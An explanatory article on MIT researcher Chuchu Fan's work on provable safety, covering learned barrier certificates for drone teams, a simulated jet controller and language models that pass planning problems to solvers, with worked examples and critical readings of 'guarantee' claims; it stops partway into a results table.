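# Chuchu Fan's case for provable safety in learned robot controllers and AI planners

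## Why Fan says learned systems need proofs

Chuchu Fan is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She develops mathematical proofs that autonomous machines, including those that use machine learning, are safe. She studied automation at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then earned a doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under the computer scientist Sayan Mitra. Her dissertation, *Formal methods for safe autonomy* (2019), won the Association for Computing Machinery's 2020 Doctoral Dissertation Award. After a postdoctoral year at Caltech, she joined MIT in August 2020, where she leads the Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab, or REALM. The lab works on drones, satellites, self-driving cars and medical devices, and more recently on language models that plan tasks for robots.

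### Controllers, specifications and formal methods

A controller is the program that decides, many times a second, what a machine does next, such as how much thrust each rotor of a drone gets or how far a car's wheels turn. Engineers traditionally write controllers by hand, working from equations for the machine's motion. A learned controller is usually a neural network, which is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training program runs the network in simulation or on recorded data and adjusts the numbers until the machine scores well. Nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up following or can easily work it out from the numbers.

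Engineers can test whether such a controller is safe by running it many times and counting the crashes. Formal methods instead prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement in every situation the proof covers, including situations nobody has tried. They need a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do. "The drone flies safely" is too vague to prove, but "the drone is always at least one meter from every other drone" is precise enough to write as d(t) ≥ 1 for every time t, where d is the distance in meters to the nearest drone. Formal methods also need a mathematical model of how the machine moves, and the proof applies to the real drone only as far as that model is accurate.

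Computer chips are the standard success story for formal methods. MIT's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2023), a profile of Fan, retells how a mathematician found an error in the division circuitry of Intel's Pentium processor in 1994. Recalling and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, and the company then invested heavily in formal methods. But a chip is easier to verify than a delivery drone, because arithmetic determines the right answer to a division and Intel had the complete design of the circuit. An engineer trying to prove that a drone is safe has to decide what counts as safe and approximate the wind.

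Fan's dissertation was about getting proofs for machines of the second kind. ACM's award citation, *Chuchu Fan*, credits her with the first algorithms that combine data with sensitivity analysis for the "bounded verification of nonlinear hybrid systems." Bounded verification covers a fixed stretch of time. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with abrupt switches, like a car that goes from cruising to braking. Sensitivity analysis examines how far apart two runs can drift if they start close together.

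An invented example shows why that last idea is useful. Suppose a cart may start anywhere on a one-meter strip, and an engineer wants to know whether it can hit a wall in the next ten seconds. There are infinitely many starting points, so no number of test runs covers them all. But suppose the engineer can show that any two runs stay within twice their initial distance of each other during that time. Ten simulated runs can be started ten centimeters apart so that every possible start is within five centimeters of a simulated one, which means every possible run stays within ten centimeters of a simulated run. If all ten simulated runs stay more than ten centimeters from the wall, the cart can't hit it.

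Ten runs would be weak evidence without the bound on drift, which the engineer has to find. For "black box" systems, where engineers lack a complete model, Fan developed a verification method that led to a tool called DryVR. ACM says the method draws partly on "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework for learning from samples in which a conclusion has a high stated probability of being wrong by no more than a small stated amount. So her early work already included a statistical step for cases where engineers had no complete model.

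### The case against relying on performance

Fan has criticized learned systems in nearly the same words for years. In the abstract for her June 2021 UC San Diego seminar, *Building Dependable and Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, she wrote that learning-based methods can be "extremely brittle in practice" and "are not designed to be verifiable." She used the same sentence for a talk at Georgia Tech on November 11, 2022. A brittle controller does well in situations like those in its training but fails in one that looks only slightly different. Verifiability is a problem because engineers choose a network design for how well it learns, and it may be very hard to prove anything about the resulting formula.

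In the MIT profile, Fan says learned systems fail because they react poorly to new data, which researchers call poor generalization, and because they lack formal guarantees. The profile's writer adds that people find it hard to explain how a trained model reached a decision, and asks how anyone can trust such a machine. Fan answers, "At REALM, we give every machine learning algorithm a proof."

The profile doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but they are of different kinds. Poor generalization causes crashes, while a missing guarantee only means that nobody can know in advance that a controller will be safe, even if it goes on to work perfectly for thirty years. Explanation is a separate problem, because an engineer could prove that a drone never comes within a meter of another drone and still not know why it turned left. Fan told MIT that her lab explores "why and how a system makes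 its decisions" and also proves that the system meets its safety specification. For a machine that might hit somebody, the proof is arguably more valuable than the explanation.

By 2023 she was arguing that engineers trade transparency and guarantees of safety or stability for learned controllers' impressive performance on hard robotics problems. She made this argument in the abstract of her University of Maryland talk, *From Neural Certificates to Certificate-based RL in Large-Scale Autonomy Design* (2023), and repeated it on May 29, 2024, at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, in *Neural Certificates and LLMs in Large-Scale Autonomy Design* (2024). In both talks she proposed training a safety certificate alongside the controller. A certificate is a function that, if it meets certain conditions in every relevant state, proves the controlled system safe or stable. She also uses it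 during training so that the safety requirement shapes the controller from the start.

In both abstracts Fan calls these certificates "concise, data-driven proofs." Data can be used to find a candidate certificate and to show that it meets its conditions at a million sampled states, but a proof must also cover the states between those samples.

The argument gets stronger as more machines run the same software, because they all share its flaws, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. In announcing Fan's October 2020 thesis-award talk, the University of Illinois warned that a single design defect "can wreak havoc across thousands of deployed instances" of a self-driving car, drone or medical device.

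### The three levels of safety

In Lizzie Roehrs's *CSL alum ChuChu Fan wins PhD Thesis Award* (2020), published soon after Fan started at MIT, Mitra said he hoped she would "bend the engineering practice and certification of critical systems" toward rigorous methods. Fan's June 2026 article in Machine Design, *In Robotics Adoption, Safety Is Just as Important as Capability*, addresses the people responsible for that practice. It is written for companies that want to sell robots, and she begins with the market.

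Fan writes that investors and journalists reward capability, and that a lively demo impresses them more than a detailed safety report does. But she argues that safety "determines adoption," because a robot goes on sale only once lawyers, regulators and insurers agree, and they want to see that somebody has understood, measured and reduced the risks. One serious accident often ends a project. She cites Uber and General Motors, which both abandoned self-driving programs after high-profile accidents.

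"Determines" is probably too strong. Self-driving programs are also very expensive, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of an accident from the effect of the expense. A weaker claim would be enough for her argument, which is that a robot no insurer will cover is very hard to sell, even if it performs well in demos.

Fan then divides safety into three levels. Functional safety means that the robot reliably obeys hard constraints against harming people or property, whatever its task. She wants this to be proactive, making some unsafe actions impossible, and reactive, so that the robot responds safely when its surroundings change. Even this level is difficult to achieve. Factory robots often work in segregated cells, away from people, and Fan writes that, despite real progress in theory, many companies "still struggle to reliably enforce these safety guarantees in real-world systems."

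Behavioral safety means that people can predict and understand what the robot will do. Failures of behavioral safety may hurt nobody, but they erode trust and disrupt work. Fan compares working next to a robot to air travel. Flying at 30,000 feet and 500 miles per hour should feel extremely dangerous, but most passengers board without worrying because flying is so predictable that accidents make the news. She wants people to feel the same way around robots.

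System-level safety concerns the overall risk of putting robots into a business, a worksite or a home. For an insurer, this means estimating how likely failures are and how bad they would be, then using both to estimate the expected cost. Fan calls it "an extraordinary challenge" because so little data exists on robots working around people for long periods, largely because robots aren't yet functionally and behaviorally safe enough to do so. The lack of data in turn makes robots harder to deploy, because somebody has to measure the risk first.

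Proofs fit the first of these levels much better than the others. "Never touch a person at more than this speed" is a specification, while "behave in a way that a warehouse worker finds predictable" isn't one yet, though parts of it might become one. The answer to the insurer's question is a number that depends on how often people trip, children run out and sensors get dirty. Fan doesn't mention proofs or formal methods anywhere in the body of the article. The air travel comparison also suggests that proofs are only part of what makes people trust a system. Engineers do use formal methods in aircraft control systems, as the MIT profile notes, but passengers' confidence also rests on decades of flights, and robots lack that kind of record. Proofs might help break the circle, because a convincing proof of functional safety could get robots out of their cells, and the data could then start to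 come in.

### What clean test runs can rule out

Fan writes in Machine Design that, without better tools, companies may fall back on brute-force testing, running the robot again and again in the real world and hoping that the rare failures show up. She objects that this is costly and inefficient, and that it may still miss improbable but important problems. She gives no figures, but the following calculation, which is standard statistics and not hers, shows how large the problem is.

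Suppose a robot fails on each run with the same unknown probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the engineer can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests don't establish that. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a fleet doing 10,000 tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

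Ruling out failure rates above one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. At ten minutes a run, that is about 57 years of nonstop running for one robot, or three weeks for a thousand robots. The formula also assumes that future runs will have the same chance of failure as the test runs. If the company updates the software or ships the robot to a building with glass walls, the old runs no longer count in the same way. Road vehicles need even more testing. Validating a self-driving car with high confidence may take tens of billions of miles, according to *Shuo Feng*, MIT Technology Review's profile of the Tsinghua University researcher.

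Feng responded to that figure by designing better tests. He treats the problem as estimating rare events. If an engineer can make dangerous situations come up more often in testing, and then correct for that in the estimate, far fewer miles may be enough. This is a real gap in the case for proofs, because other kinds of testing may work even though brute-force testing is hopeless. A company reading Fan's article could reasonably spend its money on better tests instead.

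Engineers still need statistics when they have a proof. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes Mitra's later work on "perception contracts," which state how wrong a vehicle's sensors may be. His team proved that if the error stays within a narrow enough range, engineers can ensure that the vehicle is safe. They have to measure how often fog or solar glare pushes the error outside that range. The proof narrows what they need to measure, because they can study the sensors directly instead of waiting for crashes.

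### Whether Fan's position has moved

The 2026 article looks like a retreat from the MIT profile. The profile describes a proof for every learning algorithm, while the article describes companies struggling to enforce hard constraints and an overall risk that has to be estimated from data that barely exists. The two are also further apart in time than their dates suggest. The profile is dated June 2023, but it shares its title with a February 2022 video, MIT ILP's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2022), which has segments called "Policies and Proofs of Machine Learning" and "Guaranteeing the Right Policy."

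Fan's talks from late 2025 don't sound like those of someone losing confidence in guarantees. On October 3 she gave a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, *Neural Certificates for Safe Robotic System Planning and Control*, and on October 30 she used the same abstract for WPI's *Robotics Engineering Colloquium Speaking Series* (2025). The abstract introduces a certificate that "guarantees safety for arbitrarily large" teams of robots, even though each robot sees only what is near it. A week later she gave a talk at RPI, *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously* (2025). In early 2026 she was more guarded about how generative AI models should choose and use tools, saying in MIT's *A better method for planning complex visual tasks* that "there is still a long way to go," but that is a separate problem from certifying a controller.

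The caution in the 2026 article also appears in earlier accounts of her work. The 2020 University of Illinois announcement listed inaccurate models among the reasons safety guarantees are hard to provide, and described her methods as "promising." The MIT profile mentions a 2021 project with Ford to predict the probability of future collisions, and a NASA-sponsored roadmap to 2045 for verifying autonomous systems. She was doing statistical work and planning for the long term when she promised the proofs.

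She was most likely answering different questions for different people. She tells other researchers what her methods can guarantee about a system she has modeled, and she tells companies what it takes to put a robot in a building full of people. The struggles she describes when addressing companies are the companies' own. The line about giving every algorithm a proof still goes further than her later writing, and it's best to read it as a slogan for the lab.

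In the 2025 abstract, Fan separates robot teams whose dynamics (the equations for how each robot moves) are known from teams whose dynamics are unknown. With known dynamics, she trains the certificate and the controllers together and accounts for the limits of the robots' motors. With unknown dynamics, she blends the certificate into reinforcement learning, in which the robots improve by trial and error, to get controllers that are "high-performance and safe." A proof needs a model, so "safe" in the second case must either rest on a model that the robots learn or mean something weaker than in the first.

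## Safety certificates for drone teams and a simulated jet

A safety certificate lets an engineer prove that a drone will never crash by checking a condition one state at a time, instead of working out the drone's whole future from every state it might be in.

### A drone flying at a wall

The certificate for safety is a barrier function. It turns the machine's state, such as its position and speed, into a single number h, which is non-negative on a set of safe states. In every state where h ≥ 0, the machine must have some allowed action, meaning one within the limits of its motors, that keeps

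dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it can't fall at all. So a controller that always picks such an action never lets the machine leave the safe set.

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall d meters away, at v meters per second, and can brake at up to a meters per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) meters to stop. A natural choice is therefore

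h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If the drone brakes at rate b, then dh/dt = −v + v·b/a.

At d = 10 m, v = 6 m/s and a = 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 6 m and h = 4. With k = 1, the condition becomes −6 + 2b ≥ −4, so the drone must brake at 1 m/s² or more. If it is still flying at 6 m/s when d = 6 m, then h = 0 and it must brake fully, at 3 m/s². At the same speed and a distance of 12 m or more, it doesn't have to brake.

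This h works because full braking makes dh/dt zero, which satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0. The simpler choice h = d fails because a drone one meter from the wall at 6 m/s has h = 1, and h is falling at 6 m/s at that moment however hard the drone brakes.

The proof guarantees safety only if the drone can brake at a rate of at least a. If a weak battery cuts the real braking to 2.5 m/s², a drone that starts braking 6 m from the wall hits it at about 2.4 m/s.

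A barrier function can also serve as a safety filter, which lets the drone pursue its task and changes an action only if that action would break the condition. If the drone were ten meters from the wall, the filter would replace a command to coast with one to brake at 1 m/s², but it would not change a command to brake at 2 m/s².

The matching certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls as the machine moves. It works like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which decreases until the pendulum comes to rest.

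### Learning a certificate from samples

Nobody can simply write down the right h for a drone that tilts, spins and shares the air with others. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that use a neural network as h. The training program samples many states and computes a penalty wherever h has the wrong sign for a state labeled safe or unsafe, or falls too fast. It then adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

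In one of the survey's examples, a satellite must stay close enough to another to observe it without colliding. Its state is six numbers giving its position and velocity, and the authors trained h on 100,000 sampled states.

A second network can learn the controller at the same time. The controller affects how fast h falls, so the same penalty can improve both networks. Dawson and colleagues credit Chang, Roohi and Gao with the first such joint training, in 2019, of a controller and a Lyapunov function. Joint training certified a larger region of states than training a certificate for a fixed controller did.

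But training checks the condition only at the samples, so it does not prove that the certificate is valid. According to the survey, zero penalty on the samples "provides only statistical evidence of validity." In six dimensions, 100,000 samples are only as dense as a grid with fewer than seven values per dimension. For a drone whose state has twelve numbers, the grid would have fewer than three values per dimension.

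Engineers have several ways to close the gap:

- **Exhaustive solvers** search for a state that violates the condition. If the solver shows that none exists, the certificate is proved. If it finds one, the engineer adds that state to the training data and tries again.
- **Limits on how fast the condition can change** extend a check from grid points to the space between them, much as the bound on drift did for the cart in the previous section. The number of points is the problem, since 100 values in each of six dimensions make a trillion.
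- **Bounds on the network's output** cover a whole box of states at once. The verifier computes a range that must contain every output the network could give in that box. If even the worst value in the range is acceptable, the box is safe. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and repeats.

All of these take a lot of computation as networks grow. In 2022 Dawson and colleagues wrote that no effective solution scaled to networks of more than about 100 neurons. Statistical bounds scale better, but they only show that a certificate is probably valid.

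The survey also suggests using an unproved certificate with a monitor that checks the certificate's condition in real time and switches to a fail-safe mode when the condition fails. That could work well for a warehouse robot that can stop where it is, but it's much less reassuring for a jet at 100 feet.

### One certificate for a drone team of any size

A certificate for the combined state of eight drones no longer applies once a ninth joins. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a "graph control barrier function," a single function h that each drone evaluates for its own surroundings. Fan is the senior author of the paper, which *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* published in 2025. Oswin So, one of her graduate students, compared the idea to walking through a crowded mall, where you watch only the people within a few meters of you.

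Within a drone's sensing radius, every other drone and every point where a laser beam hits an obstacle becomes a node in a graph. A graph neural network runs the same calculation on each neighbor and takes a weighted sum of the results, so the number of neighbors can vary. In the experiments, the weights fell to zero at the edge of the sensing radius, which matters because h must not jump when a drone comes into view.

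The paper's main theorem assumes that h satisfies the barrier condition for every drone in every state, and that there is no collision whenever every drone's h is non-negative. Under these assumptions, a team of any size will never have a collision if it starts with every h non-negative and keeps choosing actions that satisfy the condition. The proof takes the intervals between changes of neighbors one at a time. Within each interval, the condition stops h from going negative. Because h stays continuous when neighbors change, it is still non-negative at the start of the next interval. This theorem is the basis for Fan's claim about "arbitrarily large" teams.

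The theorem assumes that the engineer knows the drones' dynamics, and the paper treats them as identical for every drone. The sensing radius must be large enough for a drone to avoid whatever it detects. The other drones also have to cooperate, since whether one drone's h falls too fast depends partly on what its neighbors do.

The biggest assumption is that h is a barrier function. Training produces only a candidate, and Zhang and colleagues write that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to formally verify that their learned networks always keep the system safe. Based on the layer sizes they list, the certificate network has about 2,000 hidden neurons, roughly twenty times the limit in the 2022 survey. Verification tools have improved since that survey, but the theorem for teams of any size came out in 2025 without a proof that the trained network satisfies its premises.

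### How the drones did in tests

The authors trained the networks with eight simulated agents, which took about three hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. To label a state as safe, the training program usually ran the current controller forward 32 steps and checked that nothing collided. This check accounts for drones that are clear of everything now but moving too fast to stop, which is the problem that ruled out h = d in the wall example.

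They then tested teams of 8 to 1,024 agents in a space of fixed size, so the largest teams were 128 times as crowded as the smallest. The paper plots safety rates for each team size and gives one summary figure in the text, a rate of over 80% with more than 1,000 agents. The safety rate is the share of agents that never collide during a run, so at 80%, about 200 of 1,000 drones would hit something.

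The paper still reports an advantage of up to 40% over leading reinforcement learning methods with 1,024 agents. Results were much better in tests with 128 obstacles and up to 1,024 agents, where more than 98% of the agents both avoided collisions and reached their goals. However, these tests used simpler dynamics and gave the larger teams more room.

Zhang and colleagues say their method avoids the usual trade-off between safety and performance. That seems right for the training penalty, which they designed to allow both, but it's less clear for the finished system. As the space filled up, fewer drones reached their goals because they blocked one another and the controller couldn't resolve the deadlock. InforMARL, a rival learning method, still got nearly all its agents to their goals but had more collisions.

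One comparison method used a hand-designed barrier function with a published safety theorem. Its safety rate was close to 100%, but it still had some collisions. The authors suspect this happened because the theorem assumes continuous time, while the simulated controller acted in small time steps.

They also flew real Crazyflies, palm-sized drones with four rotors. Up to eight of them swapped places across a circle, a task in which the straight paths all cross in the middle. Six drones repeated the swap 32 times without a collision, and did it eight more times around large obstacles. In another test a person moved an obstacle unpredictably, and in the last, four drones landed on moving wheeled robots. A laptop computed the commands 50 times a second using position estimates from a tracking system. The laser readings of the obstacles were simulated.

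These are good demonstrations that the method works outside a simulator, but they are weak statistical evidence. By the calculation in the previous section, 32 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9%.

### "Guarantee" and "safety filter"

MIT News' *MIT engineers help multirobot systems stay in the safety zone* says that the training method "can guarantee their safe operation in crowded environments." REALM's *#Research featured by MIT News* also uses the word "guarantee." The theorem's guarantee does not cover the trained network. The simulations with 1,000 agents suggest that the trained system does not meet all of the theorem's conditions, whether because of the network, the time steps or the starting positions.

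Fan describes the method as "a shield, or safety filter," that lets each agent carry on with its mission while guiding it to be safe, which is closer to how it works. During training, a filter like the one in the wall example finds the safe action nearest to the task controller's command, and the network learns to imitate it. In flight, the network adds a correction to the task controller's command. The exact filter doesn't run in flight because it would have to solve for all the drones together, so nothing enforces the condition if the network gets the correction wrong.

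Fan also told MIT News that the controller is "reactive" and keeps replanning as nearby drones move. Songyuan Zhang, the lead author, contrasted this with drone shows, where each drone follows a fixed list of positions and times and can't adapt to unexpected events. This adaptability is an advantage whether or not the safety guarantee holds.

### The simulated jet

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023), an earlier REALM project, addresses a task in which safety and performance conflict. The controller must bring a machine to a goal region and keep it there without ever entering a forbidden state. The hardest test used a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables. The jet had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground while staying inside a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high.

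The usual approach is to penalize the jet for missing the goal and add a second penalty for safety violations. If the safety penalty is too small, the jet crashes, and if it's too large, training breaks down or the jet misses the goal. Some algorithms raise the safety penalty automatically while violations continue. But a jet that starts pointed at the ground may be impossible to save, in which case the penalty keeps growing until training becomes unstable.

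So and Fan used a standard reformulation from optimization called the epigraph form. Let J be the total cost of being away from the goal, and let g be the worst safety violation, which is positive if the jet ever enters a forbidden state. The problem is then to find the smallest number z for which some controller achieves

max(g, J − z) ≤ 0

The authors call z a "cost budget." For a given budget, training reduces whichever is larger, the safety violation or the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. Training therefore concentrates on safety when the budget is large and on reaching the goal when it is small. Reinforcement learning trains a controller for a range of budgets, and another network then learns the smallest workable budget for each state. The growing penalties were unstable because they multiplied the size of the training signal, which changing z never does.

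The paper compares the result with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run with several fixed penalties, and with CPPO, a version that adjusts the penalty automatically.

| Controller | Runs that stayed safe | Runs that settled at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty of 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty of 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| CPPO | 82.7% | 1.2% |
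| So and Fan's method | 82.3% | 84.3% |

The new controller was as safe as CPPO and settled at the goal about 70 times as often, but it left the corridor or hit the ground in nearly 18% of runs. Some of those runs may have been impossible to save, because the starting states were random and no one knew which ones any controller could keep safe. With a fixed, generous budget, the same method kept 85.6% of runs safe, though it almost never settled at the goal. So at least 3% of the starts were survivable but ended unsafely under the main version. The paper attributes this to small errors in the network that picks the budget.

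None of this proves that the trained controller is safe. So and Fan note that errors in the model could compromise safety, and they leave that problem to future work. Zewe (2023), in *A step toward safe and reliable autopilots for flying*, reports that they also wanted to try the algorithm on hardware, where the dynamics won't match the model.

Fan told Zewe that many people had looked at the problem but had not known how to handle such complex dynamics. Flight control experts had released the jet model in 2018 as a challenge for controllers. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the model but was not involved in the study, praised the study for producing "safe controllers for complex scenarios." According to So, the field should aim to "give reinforcement learning the safety and stability guarantees" that critical systems need. He called the work "a promising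 first step."

### Later work on drone teams and flight paths

REALM has since combined the two lines of work. In *Discrete GCBF proximal policy optimization for multi-agent safe optimal control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) train a graph barrier function and a team's controllers together by reinforcement learning. Unlike the earlier drone method, this one doesn't require known dynamics or an existing controller that can already do the task. However, a proof needs a known model of the dynamics, which this method doesn't have.

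*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), also from REALM, extends the budget method to teams. It proves that each agent can solve its own part of the problem, and it aims for zero safety violations. The exact solution has no violations, but a trained network only approximates that solution. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) applies the epigraph form to agents that act in continuous time.

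Another MIT group has made a stronger claim about a narrower problem, flying a drone without a map among unknown moving obstacles. *Planning system ensures a robot's flight path will remain collision-free* (Zewe, 2026) describes the group's planner, SANDO. Kota Kondo, lead author of the SANDO paper, says the planner comes with "a mathematical guarantee of safety" and needs to know only the obstacles' top speed.

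Knowing an obstacle's top speed could be enough to plan a safe path around it. An obstacle that can't exceed 2 m/s will stay within six meters of its present position for the next three seconds, so a path outside that region is safe from it during that time. But the region grows with every second the planner looks ahead, which could leave little free space in a crowd. SANDO's guarantee covers a path planned in advance, whereas the REALM drones have no such path and rely on what a network learned from samples. Even so, SANDO's guarantee protects a drone only if the drone can follow the path, and a gust of wind could push it off.

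## Language models that pass planning problems to a solver

A planner works out a whole sequence of actions in advance, such as a week's travel or a factory schedule, while a controller picks one action at a time. Proofs are often easier to get for plans because a solver can produce them. A solver is software that takes a problem stated as formal constraints and either finds a solution or reports that none exists. But an expert usually has to write the constraints.

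Fan wants large language models to translate planning problems into a form that a solver can use. In MIT News' *Inroads to personalized AI trip planning*, a 2025 feature that Learnopoly reposted as *Pinsee to personalized AI travel planning*, she argues that many planning problems are naturally combinatorial optimization problems, in which the planner must search a huge number of combinations for one that satisfies several constraints. She also wants the result to be certifiable. In MIT AeroAstro's *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges*, she says her lab already formalizes experts' problems for its solvers, and that she wondered whether a language model could learn to do the same. She sees a chance to "create an interface that allows people to use tools from other domains."

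### From a request to a plan

Yilun Hao, an MIT graduate student who works with Fan, has led three studies of this idea. In the first, *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that takes a travel request in ordinary English and returns an itinerary.

Suppose a traveler wants to visit two cities in five days. The language model first writes out the steps for stating the problem: the trip has three journeys, the first on the first day, the last on the last day and the other somewhere in between. It then turns each step into code. If the days run from 0 to 4 and the journeys fall on days t₁, t₂ and t₃, the code says

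t₁ = 0, t₃ = 4, t₁ < t₂ < t₃

More code looks up flights, restaurants and hotels and adds constraints on them and on the budget. The model learns this pattern from three examples the researchers wrote by hand. The code then calls Z3, a solver for logical statements that contain arithmetic. Given enough time, Z3 will find an itinerary that satisfies all the constraints if one exists, and the language model then describes it in English.

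If no itinerary meets all the constraints, Z3 returns a set of them that can't all hold. In one example from the paper, the conflict involved the first flight. The language model looked up the route, found no flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford, and suggested a different destination. The traveler can accept a suggestion like this, refuse it or propose something else. The model then edits the code and runs the solver again.

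The researchers tested the system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States. With Claude 3 Opus writing the code, it produced a valid plan for 93.9% of 1,000 requests. GPT-4 planning alone reached 4.4%, or 0.6% when it also had to gather the information. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, reached 10% on a smaller set of 180 requests. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do alone.

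The systems also failed in different ways. GPT-4 alone delivered a plan for every request, but over 95% of those plans broke a constraint. The solver-backed system delivered a plan for 95.4% of requests, and fewer than 2% of those plans were wrong. With the weaker Mistral Large, it delivered plans for only 69.9% of requests, but 97% of those plans were valid. The system failed more often with the weaker model, but mostly by returning no plan, which is much better for a traveler than a plan with a flight that doesn't exist.

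Hao and colleagues also wrote 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips and simulated users with different preferences, such as one who wouldn't raise the budget. Within 20 rounds of suggestions, the system found a workable trip in 81.6% of cases on average. Without the solver, the model's suggestions worked in 25.2% of cases, but it had only one round, so the comparison exaggerates the solver's benefit. In a fairer test, both versions had a solver and ten rounds, but one didn't receive the reasons for failure. That version succeeded in 63.7% of cases, against 78.6% for the full system.

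### A correct answer to the wrong problem

The solver's guarantee covers only the constraints in the code. Suppose a café needs 100 kg of coffee. One supplier charges $2 per kilogram and has 150 kg to sell, and another charges $3. If the café buys x kg from the first and y kg from the second, the language model might write:

minimize 2x + 3y, with x + y = 100 and x ≤ 150

Since x + y = 100, the cost is 2(x + y) + y, or 200 + y. The cheapest plan therefore has the smallest possible y. The model has left out the rule that y can't be negative, so the solver returns x = 150 and y = −50, at a cost of $150. In effect, the café buys all 150 kg from the cheap supplier and sells 50 kg to the expensive one at that supplier's own price. With y ≥ 0 added, the best plan is x = 100 and y = 0, which costs $200.

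The solver is right both times. It can prove that no plan costs less than $150 under the first set of constraints, but that proof is useless to the café. MIT AeroAstro also says that the solver will give the right answer if the inputs are correct, so any mistake comes from the formulation. Hao gives the example that the amount of coffee can't be negative, which a person would take for granted but a language model might miss.

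### What self-checking can repair

The second study tried to catch these errors. Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, introduced LLMFP, which stands for LLM-Based Formalized Programming. Unlike the travel system, it needs no examples of the task at hand. The language model works through five stages:

1. It identifies the goal, the decisions to make and the constraints.
2. It lists every variable the code will need, with its type, its source and any requirements on it.
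3. It writes the code.
4. After the solver runs, it puts the result into a fixed format and comments on whether the result makes sense.
5. It reviews the first three stages, rewrites one that looks wrong and continues from there, up to five times.

In the first stage, the prompt directs the model to consider how each pair of decisions is related, including by common sense. This is meant to bring out constraints people don't bother to state. On a coffee supply-chain task, removing this stage cut the share of optimal plans from 64.7% to 8.6%.

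Across nine tasks, including scheduling workers, closing factories and stacking blocks, LLMFP found the optimal plan 83.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper reports gains of 37.6 and 40.7 percentage points over the best alternative, o1-preview planning alone, which puts o1-preview at about 46%. MIT AeroAstro gives the results as 85%, against 39% for the best alternative. The 39% looks like a mistake, since 39 percentage points is the average gain.

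The review stage helped a lot on some tasks. Without it, GPT-4o's score on worker scheduling fell from 92.2% to 27.3%. But removing it made no difference on the task of dividing jobs among three robots.

Self-review works best when an error has a visible symptom, such as code that crashes or a shipment of −50 kg. But suppose the cheap supplier in the café example has only 80 kg, and the model writes 150 by mistake, though this time it includes the constraint that y can't be negative. The solver returns x = 100 and y = 0 for $200, which would look sensible to a reviewer who saw only the result. The best plan the café can carry out is x = 80 and y = 20, for $220.

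Similarly, in LLMFP's warehouse task, where robots had to visit stations by the shortest route, the code sometimes replaced the supplied distance function with one that always returned 1. The solver then treated all stations as equally far apart, and the route it returned would have looked normal.

Even absurd results sometimes passed the review. In some coffee runs, the model left out the rule that a roastery can't ship more coffee than it roasts, so the cheapest plan was to deliver coffee without buying beans. The review also sometimes made the code worse. In a task about robots carrying balls between rooms, the model sometimes mistook a coding error for a shortage of time steps and added a loop that ran forever.

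Other failures came from ambiguous questions. When asked why the company used a certain supplier for a certain roastery, the model was supposed to forbid that supplier and see how the cost changed, but it sometimes wrote code that required the supplier instead. The model could not discover the intended meaning by reviewing its own work, because only the person asking knows it. Hao and colleagues admit that people would find these questions confusing too. When they added one example of the intended meaning for each type of question, the coffee results improved by 24.2% on average.

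### Planning from a picture

A robot often starts with a camera image instead of a written request. Hao, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to images in *Simulation to Rules*. Their system, VLMFP (VLM-guided formal planning), uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text.

The system writes its problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, a standard format for planning software. One file contains the rules, such as which moves the robot can make and what each move does. Another contains the objects, the starting position and the goal. The rules file can be reused for every problem of the same kind, so an error in it can spoil many plans.

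VLMFP uses two models. The researchers trained a small one on 430,000 simulated examples to describe a picture and predict what a series of actions would do. GPT-4o uses the description to write the PDDL files. The system then runs random sequences of actions through both the files and the small model and compares the results. If the small model predicts that a step to the right ends in an ice hole, but the files allow the step, GPT-4o receives the mismatch as feedback and revises the files.

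This is a better check than asking a model to review its own work, because the small model was trained separately for this job. But the small model also makes mistakes, and it predicted the results of actions correctly about 86% of the time in familiar visual styles. In a test with an unfamiliar rule, under which a player could freeze and miss a turn, it explained the rule correctly in 71.1% of cases but never applied it. If both models get a rule wrong in the same way, the comparison shows no mismatch and the planner solves the wrong puzzle.

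All the tests used layouts that the system hadn't seen. Some also changed how the objects looked.

| System and task | Success, familiar visual styles | Success, new visual styles |
|---|---|---|
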